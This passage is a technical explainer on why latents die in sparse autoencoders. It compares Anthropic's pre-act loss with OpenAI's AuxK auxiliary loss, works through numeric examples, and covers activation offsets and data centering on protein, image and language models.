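| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty on latent $i$ | $\lambda f_i\|d_i\|$ | $\lambda \tanh(4 f_i\|d_i\|)$ |
| Ramp for $\lambda$ | first 5% of steps | entire run |
| Initial encoder | $W_d^T$ | $(n/m)\,W_d^T$ |
| Initial encoder biases | zero | set from data |
| Loss on silent latents | none | pre-act loss |
| Default learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |

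The tanh function levels off at 1, so the new penalty approximately counts active latents. Its slope is about 750 times smaller at a weighted activation $f_i\|d_i\|$ of 1 than near zero. The penalty therefore shrinks strong activations little but still pushes weak ones strongly toward zero. Latents with weak activations are most at risk of dying, which may be why Anthropic paired this penalty with a much longer ramp and two further protections.

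**Biases set from data.** Before training, Anthropic runs a subset of the data through the encoder and chooses each latent's bias so that it fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs. If $q_i$ is the value that $w_i \cdot x$ exceeds on that fraction of the subset, the bias has to be

$$b_i = \theta_i - q_i$$

The fraction is 1% for an SAE with a million latents and 0.03% for one with 34 million, so about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start of training in both. Under the April recipe, half of all latents would fire, or nearly 17 million in the widest SAE, and the initial output would grow in proportion to $m$.

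Choosing the biases this way also guarantees that no latent is dead before training begins, whereas Simon and colleagues found latents that were already dead at that point on some models. Anthropic considers this initialization important for avoiding dead latents. The number of active latents per input can then fall from 10,000 to the final L0 over the whole run.

**The pre-act loss.** Anthropic describes this as a small penalty on latents that don't fire, and found it "extremely helpful" in reducing dead latents. The formula in the January note is

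$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

with $\lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}$. Neither claim comes with numbers, and Anthropic again says that it had not extensively ablated its choices.

### The printed formula is probably wrong

The formula contains the activation $f_i$, which is zero for every silent latent. A latent with a threshold of 1, a decoder vector of length 1 and a pre-activation of $-0.5$ adds 1 to the sum. Raising the pre-activation to $-0.4$ changes neither the activation nor the term, so the encoder gets no gradient. Once the latent fires, $f_i$ exceeds the threshold and the term is zero. The printed loss therefore never trains the encoder vector or the bias. It can lower the threshold, but thresholds are always positive, so lowering them can't revive a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input.

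With the pre-activation $z_i$ in place of $f_i$, the term is 1.5 at a pre-activation of $-0.5$ and 1.4 at $-0.4$. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_P}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} -\lambda_P\,\|d_i\|_2 & \text{if } z_i < \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \end{cases}$$

This raises the pre-activation on every input where the latent is inactive, however far the pre-activation is below the threshold. It matches both the name of the loss and Anthropic's remark that inactive latents get a gradient.

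The $f_i$ in the January note is almost certainly a misprint. Outside researchers who follow Anthropic's recipe have used the pre-activation instead, in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) for JumpReLU SAEs and in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) for transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Anthropic's next major paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), doesn't settle the matter. It describes the loss as the sum of a reconstruction term and a tanh sparsity penalty, and refers to earlier work for further details of the training setup.

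### What the pre-act loss does to a dead latent

The coefficient is only $3 \times 10^{-6}$ because the pre-act gradient applies so often. A latent with a density of $10^{-4}$ gets the ordinary gradient on one input in 10,000 and the pre-act gradient on the other 9,999, over which the coefficient adds up to about 0.03. That is small compared with the ordinary gradient of a useful latent, but a dead latent gets no ordinary gradient to oppose it.

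Adam makes the push much stronger than one would expect from the coefficient. Once gradients from when the latent was active have faded from Adam's running averages, Adam scales the small, steady gradient up to a full-sized step. At the default learning rate, the bias then rises by about 0.0002 per step. This rise alone would make a latent whose best pre-activation is 0.5 below its threshold fire again within about 2,500 steps, provided that clipping doesn't shrink its gradients to almost nothing.

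Unlike resampling and ghost gradients, the pre-act loss doesn't use the residual, so it doesn't direct a latent toward badly reconstructed inputs. Its gradient on the encoder vector points toward the average of the inputs on which the latent is silent. The latent first fires on whichever inputs bring it closest to its threshold, and the ordinary loss must then train it to be useful. If that fails, the sparsity penalty pushes the latent back down, and the cycle can repeat. A latent caught in this cycle would count as alive while contributing little, so a low share of dead latents is weaker evidence of useful capacity under this recipe than under the April recipe.

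*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) both use a coefficient of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, ten times Anthropic's. The second paper, which trains transcoders on image models, also replaces the penalty with the negative of the pre-activation, summed over all latents. This is simpler, but it keeps raising the pre-activation after a latent fires, so it works against the sparsity penalty on active latents.

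### Anthropic's later work and the cost of training silent latents

Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU and the tanh penalty for cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, aiming for an L0 in the low hundreds. The combination gave modestly lower squared error than the alternatives at a given L0, but Ameisen and colleagues suspected that other activation functions and penalties could perform about as well.

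Ameisen and colleagues also identified a drawback of giving silent latents a gradient. When only a few hundred of several million latents are active, skipping the inactive ones could avoid most of the decoder's computation and much of the encoder's backward pass. In a cross-layer transcoder, this could in principle reduce total computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers. But JumpReLU's approximate gradient also reaches inactive latents, so skipping them would change the training. They thought it plausible that this part of the gradient doesn't matter, but hadn't tested this. The pre-act loss makes the problem worse because it acts on every silent latent at every step.

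*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) gets part of the saving while keeping those gradients on the encoder. Its public library follows Anthropic's recommendations for initialization and training, and switches to a sparse computation of the decoder's output once few enough latents are active. In a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 latents per layer, L0 fell below 100 a third of the way through training, so most of the run could use the sparse computation.

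## TopK with an auxiliary loss: ghost gradients in a cheaper form

In June 2024, between Anthropic's two recipes, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an SAE design that keeps the central idea of ghost gradients, which is to train dead latents to predict the residual. Their auxiliary loss, AuxK, trains only a few hundred dead latents on each input. They combined it with TopK and tied initialization.

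### How latents die under TopK

The SAE computes $f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_e(x - b_d))$ and $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$, and the main loss is just the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. (Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced this kind of autoencoder in 2013.) With $r = x - \hat{x}$ as before, the encoder gradient for latent $i$ on one input is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = -2\,\mathbf{1}[z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}]\,(r \cdot d_i)\,\bar{x}$$

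The L1 penalty's constant push toward zero is gone, but a latent now gets a gradient only when it outranks nearly all the others.

With $k$ fixed, latents fire less often on average as the SAE gets wider. Suppose the pre-activations on an input are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread. With $k = 32$ and 32,768 latents, a latent's pre-activation has to be about 3.1 standard deviations above zero for it to fire. With 2 million latents, it has to be about 4.2 above, which happens on one token in 65,000, or about 150 times in 10 million tokens. If one latent's encoder vector is 30% shorter than the others, its pre-activations are 30% smaller, so the same cutoff is about 6 of its own standard deviations above zero, and it would fire about once in 800 million tokens. The latents that do fire keep training and can raise the cutoff further.

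However, a latent that dies because others outrank it can recover more easily than one that dies under a ReLU. The cutoff depends on the other latents, so if their pre-activations fall, a dead latent can get back into the top $k$ without any change to its own weights.

TopK alone still does not prevent dead latents. When Gao and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, with $k = 32$ and no countermeasures, 90% of the latents were dead.

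### The AuxK loss, step by step

A latent counts as dead once it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on batches of 131,072 tokens, so this takes only about 76 steps. For each input, the method then does the following:

1. It takes the pre-activations that the encoder has already computed and selects the 512 dead latents with the largest ones. Call this set $S$.
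2. It decodes those latents alone, which gives a prediction of the residual, $\hat{r} = \sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)\, d_i$.
3. It computes the squared error $\|r - \hat{r}\|_2^2$ and normalizes it for that token.
4. It multiplies the result by 1/32 and adds it to the main loss.

The auxiliary loss is normalized because the residual shrinks as the SAE improves, and the loss would otherwise shrink with it. The paper doesn't give the exact divisor, but $\|r\|_2^2$ is the natural choice. The normalized loss is then 1 if the dead latents output nothing and 0 if they predict the residual perfectly.

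In very large SAEs, the auxiliary loss was occasionally NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0). A single NaN can spread to every weight and ruin the run, so Gao and colleagues set the auxiliary loss to zero whenever this happened.

In pseudocode for one input:

```
dead  = tokens_since_fired > 10_000_000
r     = stop_grad(x - x_hat)
S     = indices of the 512 largest z among dead latents
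r_hat = W_d[:, S] @ relu(z[S])
aux   = sum((r - r_hat)**2) / sum(r**2)
if isnan(aux): aux = 0
loss  = loss + aux / 32
```

Gao and colleagues set the number of dead latents used in the auxiliary loss to a power of two close to half the length of the activation vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small. They found training not very sensitive to this number or to the loss's weight of 1/32. The weight matters little because Adam largely cancels a constant factor here too, provided that epsilon, the small constant Adam adds to its divisor, is much smaller than the gradients. Averaging over such large batches can make the gradients tiny, so to be safe they set epsilon to $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$, well below the usual $10^{-8}$.

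### The ReLU on dead latents

The formula in the paper doesn't show whether a dead latent with a negative pre-activation contributes to the prediction. Public ports of OpenAI's released code settle the question. *k sparse autoencoder*, for example, selects the dead latents and then applies a ReLU to their pre-activations. It also holds the target $r$ constant, so the auxiliary loss doesn't train the live latents. (It isn't an exact copy of the published method, since it normalizes over the whole batch instead of per token.)

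The ReLU matters a great deal. For a selected latent with a positive pre-activation, and leaving out the constant factors, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}}{\partial z_i} = -2\,(r - \hat{r}) \cdot d_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,(r - \hat{r})$$

When a latent's pre-activation is negative, its activation and gradient are both zero. AuxK can therefore revive latents whose positive pre-activations are too small to reach the top $k$, but unlike ghost gradients, it can't revive a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input.

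In most TopK SAEs this gap does little harm. If the encoder's inputs are spread fairly evenly around zero, a randomly chosen encoder vector gives a positive pre-activation on about half of them, so nearly every dead latent gets some gradient. (On some protein models, whose activations have a different shape, AuxK fails.)

### A worked example

Take an SAE with $k = 1$, no biases and two latents. Latent A's encoder and decoder vectors are both $(1, 0)$. Latent B's encoder vector is $(0, 0.4)$ and its decoder vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The two data points are $P = (3, 0)$ and $Q = (1, 2)$.

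On $P$ the pre-activations of A and B are 3 and 0, and on $Q$ they are 1 and 0.8. TopK keeps A both times, so B is dead even though its pre-activation on $Q$ is positive. With A alone, the output on $Q$ is $(1, 0)$, which leaves a residual of $(0, 2)$ and a squared error of 4.

AuxK decodes B alone and gets $\hat{r} = 0.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64)$. The remaining error $r - \hat{r}$ is $(-0.48, 1.36)$, and its dot product with B's decoder vector is 0.8. This is positive, so gradient descent raises B's pre-activation.

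We leave out the weight of 1/32 and the normalization, which Adam would largely cancel, and take one plain gradient step on $Q$ with a learning rate of 0.05. B's encoder vector becomes $(0.08, 0.56)$, and its decoder vector, rescaled to length one, becomes $(0.53, 0.85)$. B's pre-activation on $Q$ is now 1.2, higher than A's 1, so B fires. The squared error on $Q$ drops from 4 to about 1.1, and the ordinary loss trains B from then on. A still fires on $P$, where B's pre-activation is only 0.24.

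If B's encoder vector had started at $(0, -0.4)$, its pre-activation would have been $-0.8$ on $Q$ and zero on $P$. The ReLU would have set its auxiliary activation to zero on both inputs, so B would have stayed dead.

$P$ also shows one way to get a NaN. Latent A reconstructs $P$ perfectly, so the residual is zero, and dividing by the residual's squared length gives 0/0. Gao and colleagues don't say what caused the NaNs in their runs.

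### What changed from ghost gradients

Gao and colleagues describe AuxK as similar to ghost gradients and cite Jermyn and Templeton's note. Some later papers call AuxK "ghost grad". So the idea was back in use three months after Anthropic dropped it, though almost every detail had changed.

| | Ghost gradients | AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| Dead after | 2 million tokens without firing | 10 million tokens without firing |
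| Activation of dead latents | exponential | ReLU |
| Latents trained on each input | all dead latents | the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations |
| Target | residual | residual |
| Length of the prediction | fixed at half the residual | not fixed |
| Scale of the loss | equal to the main squared error | normalized per token, times 1/32 |
| Gradient if the pre-activation is always negative | yes | no |
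| Extra cost | about double | about 10% |

AuxK does not fix the length of the prediction, and this changes when a pre-activation rises. With ghost gradients, a lone dead latent's pre-activation rises only if its decoder vector is within 60 degrees of the residual. With AuxK, $(r - \hat{r}) \cdot d_i$ equals $r \cdot d_i - z_i$ for a lone latent, so the pre-activation $z_i$ rises whenever it is less than $r \cdot d_i$, the residual's component along $d_i$. If $z_i$ is small, this can hold at almost any angle below 90 degrees between the decoder vector and the residual. B met this condition in the example, with a pre-activation of 0.8 and a residual component of 1.6 along its decoder vector.

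The pre-activation also stops rising once it reaches that length. AuxK therefore trains a dead latent to reconstruct a missing part of the input at the right size, as it would have to if it were live. The ghost loss had no such stopping point because it rescaled the prediction regardless of the pre-activations.

AuxK takes less computation than ghost gradients because it decodes only 512 more latents per input. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU code that skips inactive latents in almost every operation, so the encoder's forward pass accounts for much of the remaining computation, and AuxK reuses the result of that pass. Ghost gradients decode every dead latent on every input, or about 1.9 million in an SAE with 2 million latents of which 90% are dead.

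Training only 512 dead latents per token is still enough to include most of them, at least on average. A batch of 131,072 tokens has 67 million places, or about 36 for each of those 1.9 million dead latents. The places go to the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, however, so dead latents still compete with each other. Being selected is easier than in the main TopK step, because live latents are excluded and there are 16 times as many places as with $k = 32$.

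### How well it worked for OpenAI

In their ablation on the SAE with 2 million latents, Gao and colleagues credit the reduction in dead latents mostly to the combination of AuxK and tied initialization. With either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell for the rest of training. Without AuxK, dead latents got no gradient, so those that came back with tied initialization alone must have done so because the shared bias or the competing latents changed.

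Tied initialization also substantially lowered the reconstruction error in a separate test with 131,072 latents.

Their largest SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. At the end of training, 7% of its latents were dead, leaving about 15 million alive. Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents, published a month earlier, had fewer than 12 million alive by the same 10-million-token test. The models and the amount of training differ, so AuxK may not explain the whole gap, but the result is strong evidence that a very wide SAE doesn't have to lose most of its latents.

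Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train this SAE until its loss leveled off. Since the number of dead latents fell during training in the ablation, a longer run might have left less than 7% of latents dead. They also noticed, but did not systematically test, that lowering the learning rate reduced the number of dead latents.

Width may still cause problems beyond this size. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the loss to level off grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. If $k$ stays fixed, each latent in an SAE with 128 times as many latents would, on average, fire less than a fifth as many times during training. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens on which each latent gets a gradient would approach zero.

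Their density histograms lacked the ultralow density cluster that Bricken and colleagues had found. AuxK probably explains part of this. A latent that fires less than once in 10 million tokens is classed as dead much of the time, and the auxiliary gradients it then gets tend to revive it, so $10^{-7}$ is a rough lower limit on density. This fits Anthropic's view that the cluster consists of latents that are still dying.

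Methods other than AuxK also worked. The ReLU SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained for comparison generally had as few dead latents as the TopK ones, or fewer. On GPT-2 small, they resampled these SAEs four times, once every 12,500 or 25,000 steps. The runs lasted about 390,000 steps, so the latents had to stay alive without resampling for most of training. On GPT-4, they replaced resampling with two parts of Anthropic's April recipe, the gradual sparsity penalty and the free decoder norms.

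These baselines strengthen the case for TopK, because its lower reconstruction error can't be due to the ReLU SAEs having more dead latents. But older methods did just as well as AuxK when the same researchers used them, which weakens the case for AuxK. The fixed-width comparisons used 32,768 and 131,072 latents, though, so they don't show that resampling would work as well at 2 million or 16 million, where AuxK had its most impressive results.

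### Later uses and variants

AuxK has since spread to designs quite unlike OpenAI's. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) replace single latents with small groups that share a subspace, so that one group can represent something like the cycle of the months. A TopK rule selects whole groups, and an AuxK-style auxiliary loss, which they call a "stabilization heuristic", trains the inactive coordinates on the residual.

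*Cross-Layer TopK*, from November 2026, adapts AuxK to cross-layer transcoders. Its main model has 32,768 latents at each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, or about 1.2 million, and keeps the 360 highest-scoring ones across all layers for each token. The auxiliary loss pools the dead latents of all layers in the same way and has the usual weight of 1/32. At the end of training, 3.2% of the latents were dead, compared with 3.0% in two other TopK variants and 41.2% in a JumpReLU version with Anthropic's pre-act loss.

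The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either AuxK or the pre-act loss, so the gap doesn't establish that AuxK is better. The TopK models also started with 3,600 active latents per token and reduced this number over the first quarter of training, which gave latents a gentler start. The JumpReLU model used a quadratic sparsity penalty, which can itself kill many latents. None of the models had encoder biases, so the JumpReLU model lacked Anthropic's initialization of the biases from data. The result does show that AuxK can work without tied initialization, since these encoders and decoders started from separate random weights.

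As written, the auxiliary loss in *Cross-Layer TopK* has no ReLU. The selection score treats all negative pre-activations as zero, so latents with negative pre-activations are selected only when there are too few with positive ones. When they are selected, they keep their negative values and get a gradient, which closes the gap in AuxK. In the example above, this would rescue the version of latent B that starts with a pre-activation of $-0.8$ on $Q$. One step would raise the pre-activation to 0.4, but it would also turn B's decoder vector away from the residual, lowering their cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.72, because a negative activation reduces the error most when the decoder vector points the opposite way.

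Another variant starts before latents die. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) reports that latents in OpenAI's public SAEs closely follow a Zipf curve, in which a latent's firing frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, except that the rarest latents fire less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde argues that these latents get too few updates to stay useful and eventually die.

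Ayonrinde's loss, `aux_zipf_loss`, has the same form as AuxK but trains these "dying" latents. A latent counts as dying if it is among the rarest 25% and fires less than 60% as often as the fitted curve predicts for its rank. SAEs trained with both losses had fewer dead latents than SAEs trained without `aux_zipf_loss`.

The paper goes further with Feature Choice, a rule under which each latent picks the tokens in the batch on which it is most active. Every latent then fires in every batch, so dead latents are impossible by construction. For the same reason, a count of zero says nothing about whether the latents are useful. Ayonrinde lists zero dead latents at widths of 16 million and 34 million, but describes experiments only up to 32 times the activation width, which is 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small. (The paper also assigns OpenAI's 90% figure to the SAE with 16 million latents, when it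 belongs to the ablation with 2 million.)

### Latents that AuxK doesn't save

AuxK can fail even in small SAEs if L0 is low enough. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built 768-dimensional synthetic activations from 16,384 known directions, with about 34 active at a time. The directions are correlated and arranged in hierarchies, like "dog" under "animal". They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, using L0 values from 15 to 45 and five random seeds for each value.

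Two of the architectures, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, used AuxK. BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. Matryoshka SAEs, here built on BatchTopK, sum the losses of nested dictionaries, so the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the input by themselves, then the first 512, and so on. At an L0 of 15, both had more dead latents despite AuxK, and the problem was much worse for the Matryoshka SAEs. This seemed to explain why their latents matched the true directions less well at low L0.

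Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a million samples, in which an average latent at this L0 would fire about 3,700 times. They found that these latents do fire occasionally, but so rarely that they still counted as dead during training. AuxK was therefore training them, yet they didn't recover, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take as a sign that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima.

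This may be because AuxK trains hundreds of dead latents to reconstruct the residual together. If 384 of them, the number used here, have orthogonal decoder vectors and contribute equally, each one's activation settles at about 5% of the residual's length. But to fire, a latent needs a larger activation than live latents that represent large parts of the input, and the cutoff is higher when fewer latents can fire. AuxK can therefore train a latent to reconstruct its share of the residual well and still leave its activation too small for it to fire. However, the residual is larger at low L0, which increases these activations, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

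For the Matryoshka SAEs there is a more specific problem. The standard AuxK target is the residual of the full SAE, but a latent among the first 128 has to help with the much larger residual that those 128 leave on their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compute a separate auxiliary loss for each nested dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux},m} = \min\!\left(\frac{|D_m|}{k_{\text{aux}}},\, 1\right) \|\hat{r}_m - (x - \hat{x}_m)\|_2^2$$

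$\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, $D_m$ is the set of dead latents in dictionary $m$ but not in any smaller one, and $\hat{r}_m$ is their prediction. The factor in front shrinks the loss when few latents are dead, much like Google DeepMind's correction to ghost gradients. This version left fewer latents dead and produced better SAEs, especially at low L0, but it didn't eliminate the problem.

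Dead latents were avoidable on this data. Standard L1 SAEs had no trouble with them as long as the penalty rose gradually, even without an auxiliary loss. Matching Pursuit SAEs had none in any setting. They select latents one at a time, always taking the one that best fits the residual left by earlier selections, so a latent that fits the residual can be selected even if others fit the whole input better. They also had the best reconstruction of all the architectures tested, but their latents matched the true directions poorly.

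## When auxiliary losses fail: the shape of the activations

AuxK is often enough to keep latents alive. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used it in all eight of its training runs, and no more than 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at any recorded checkpoint. But Simon and colleagues found models on which most latents stay dead with or without AuxK. They trained TopK SAEs with the same architecture, width and sparsity on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Across the layers of ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from under 20% to over 80%. AuxK helped on some models, but in the worst cases at least 75% of latents stayed dead.

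The affected layers differ from the others in that a few entries of their activation vectors are large and hardly change from one input to the next.

### Dead before training starts

Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. In these SAEs the biases start at zero, so before training a latent's pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input, so only the second part, the signal, depends on what the input contains. Suppose one entry of $x$ is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the encoder vector has length one and a weight of 0.01 on the large entry, the shift is 10 and the signal has a standard deviation of about 1, so the latent fires on every input. If the weight is $-0.01$ instead, the shift is $-10$ and the latent never fires.

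Simon and colleagues measure the size of the problem with

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with the scale factor in the ghost gradient loss.) For random encoder vectors of length one in $n$ dimensions, the shifts of different latents have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{n}$, and the signal of a typical latent has a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{n}$. The ratio of the two is $\gamma$, whatever the dimension.

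A latent with a negative shift can still fire if the signal on some input is large enough. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Simon and colleagues test on 100,000 inputs, which gives $C = 4.26$. A latent whose shift is further below zero than that has a negative pre-activation on every input. They call such a latent dead by ReLU, and the expected share is

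$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

At $\gamma = 10$, the standard deviation of the shifts is ten times that of the signal. A latent is then dead if its shift is more than 0.426 standard deviations below the mean shift of zero, which is true of about 34% of latents.

Under TopK, a positive pre-activation isn't enough. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much that nearly the same $k$ latents have the largest pre-activations on every input. To fire, another latent has to reach the level that only $k$ of the $m$ shifts exceed, which is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/m)$ standard deviations above zero. The share that never gets there is

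$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, $t_k$ is 2.42, so at $\gamma = 10$ about 98% of latents are dead, including the 34% with negative pre-activations. The table gives both predictions for other values of $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 10 | 34% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
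| no limit | 50% | 99.2% |

When Simon and colleagues changed the mean or the standard deviations of synthetic data, the dead share rose with $\gamma$ as predicted. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the dead share was 0.82 for ReLU deaths and 0.89 for TopK deaths, where 1 would mean that both put the layers in the same order. This is strong support for a formula with no fitted parameters. It mainly errs by predicting too many ReLU deaths when activations have heavy tails. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal is typically 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so some latents that the formula counts as dead still fire.

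Measurements of $\gamma$ should use activations normalized per token, because tokens with very large activations otherwise inflate $\sigma$ and hide the offset. In the image model DINOv3-7B, skipping this step reversed the relationship, giving a correlation of $-0.61$. Normalizing is justified because doubling a token's activation doubles all its initial pre-activations and leaves their order unchanged.

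That argument doesn't cover BatchTopK, where tokens compete for active latents and those with longer activation vectors get more of them. *Size Doesn't Matter* replaces the encoder's dot product with a cosine similarity, multiplied by a learned power of the input's length. In the paper's main experiment, which used AuxK, neither encoder left any latents dead, but the best single latent predicted labeled concepts with 81% accuracy for the cosine encoder and 67% for the standard one. AuxK kept the standard encoder's latents alive, but many of them responded mainly to the length of the activation vector.

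### Why AuxK solves only part of the problem

Most of these latents are dead before the first training step, but some revive. Simon and colleagues studied this on synthetic data, training for up to two million steps and freezing parts of the SAE to see which parts mattered.

At $\gamma = 20$, latents that were dead under TopK revived within about 200,000 steps, with or without AuxK. At first, the latents best aligned with the mean fired strongly on every input because they were learning to reconstruct the mean. Later their activations shrank, the activation needed to reach the top $k$ fell, and other latents started to fire. Freezing the shared bias $b_d$ hardly changed this.

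Latents that were dead by ReLU depended on $b_d$ entirely. Their own weights get no gradient, so they can fire only once $b_d$ has absorbed enough of the mean to remove their negative shift. When Simon and colleagues froze $b_d$, none of these latents recovered. When they let it train, its progress depended on $\gamma$:

- At $\gamma = 5$ or less, $b_d$ learned about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps.
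- At $\gamma = 20$, it had learned about 90% after two million steps.
- At $\gamma = 30$ or more, it had learned only 50% to 70% by then, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead.

The bias $b_d$ learns the mean slowly because the live latents learn to reconstruct it early in training, which removes most of the error that $b_d$ would have learned from. The latents learn it early because the encoder's gradient is multiplied by the input, so the gradient grows with the mean, and a small change in an encoder weight has a large effect. At $\gamma = 20$, $b_d$ learned 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps with all other weights frozen, but only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

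The length of the mean matters too, even when $\gamma$ is the same. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and in both about 98% of latents start out dead. But AlphaFold3's mean has a length of about 80,000, which is 160 times that of ESM3's. After the same amount of training, 98% of the latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3. (Dead shares vary with the learning rate and the length of the run, so this 98% isn't directly comparable to the 72% above.)

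Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, so $b_d$ can take a long time to reach a large mean. Even if AlphaFold3's mean activation were spread evenly over its 384 entries, each entry of $b_d$ would have to move by about 4,000. At a learning rate of 0.001, the highest Simon and colleagues tried, that would take about four million steps.

AuxK does not speed this up. Its ReLU excludes latents with negative pre-activations, and in the experiments $b_d$ learned the mean no faster with AuxK than without it. At moderate $\gamma$, AuxK still reduced the number of ReLU deaths, because it prevented new ones. The shrinking activations let some latents into the top $k$ but push others below zero. At $\gamma = 20$ without AuxK, about one latent newly died by ReLU for every two that recovered from TopK death. AuxK gives latents outside the top $k$ a gradient, which helps them stay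 above zero, and up to $\gamma = 20$ it prevented nearly all of these new deaths. At $\gamma = 30$ it prevented almost none, and most of the ReLU deaths there predated training.

Simon and colleagues found that ghost gradients helped somewhat on some models but didn't fix deaths caused by the offset. Ghost gradients use an exponential, which has a positive slope however negative the pre-activation is, but the researchers suspect that the gradient is too small when the pre-activation is very negative. The published loss rescales the dead latents' combined output, so small values alone wouldn't matter if they were similar across all the dead latents. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of anything below about $-104$ rounds to zero, and so does its slope. With AlphaFold3's mean, a typical shift is about 4,000 in either direction, so nearly every latent with a negative shift would get no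 ghost gradient.

A failure of AuxK isn't always evidence of an offset. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained TopK SAEs with AuxK on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, using between 2,048 and 16,384 latents and values of $k$ from 16 to 256. SAEs with a small $k$ took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived all of them. They didn't measure $\gamma$, so the cause could be the strong competition at low $k$ rather than an offset. As printed, their auxiliary prediction also adds the decoder bias, which may have slowed revival too. *A note on ghost grads* warns about this mistake.

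### Centering the data

If the SAE can't learn the mean fast enough, one can initialize $b_d$ to the mean. The shift is then zero for every latent, and pre-activations depend only on the input. This centering lowered the share of dead latents before training from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is only about 8, around 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without centering. With AuxK the share leveled off at around 25%, and with centering it stayed near zero throughout training.

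Centering isn't new. Bricken and colleagues initialized $b_d$ to the geometric median in 2023, but Anthropic's April 2024 recipe no longer subtracts $b_d$. Its January 2025 recipe corrects for the mean indirectly, by setting each latent's bias from data. Simon and colleagues add an explanation of when centering matters. Centering changed little on GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low, so researchers who worked only on such models would have had no reason to notice its absence.

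The choice of center can matter as much as the decision to center. On 15 of the 19 models, the mean and the geometric median were almost the same. On the other four, a few tokens with extremely large activations pulled the mean far from a typical activation. For each of these models, the table shows the share of latents that were dead before training, in the layer where the choice of center made the most difference.

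| Model | No centering | Ordinary mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

On three of the four, subtracting the ordinary mean was worse than doing nothing. The problem also occurs in ModernBERT, a language model, so it isn't confined to images and proteins.

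The latents that centering keeps from dying are also useful. Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from a protein database and counted how many could be detected by at least one latent in an ESM3 SAE with an F1 score above 0.7.

| Latents | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

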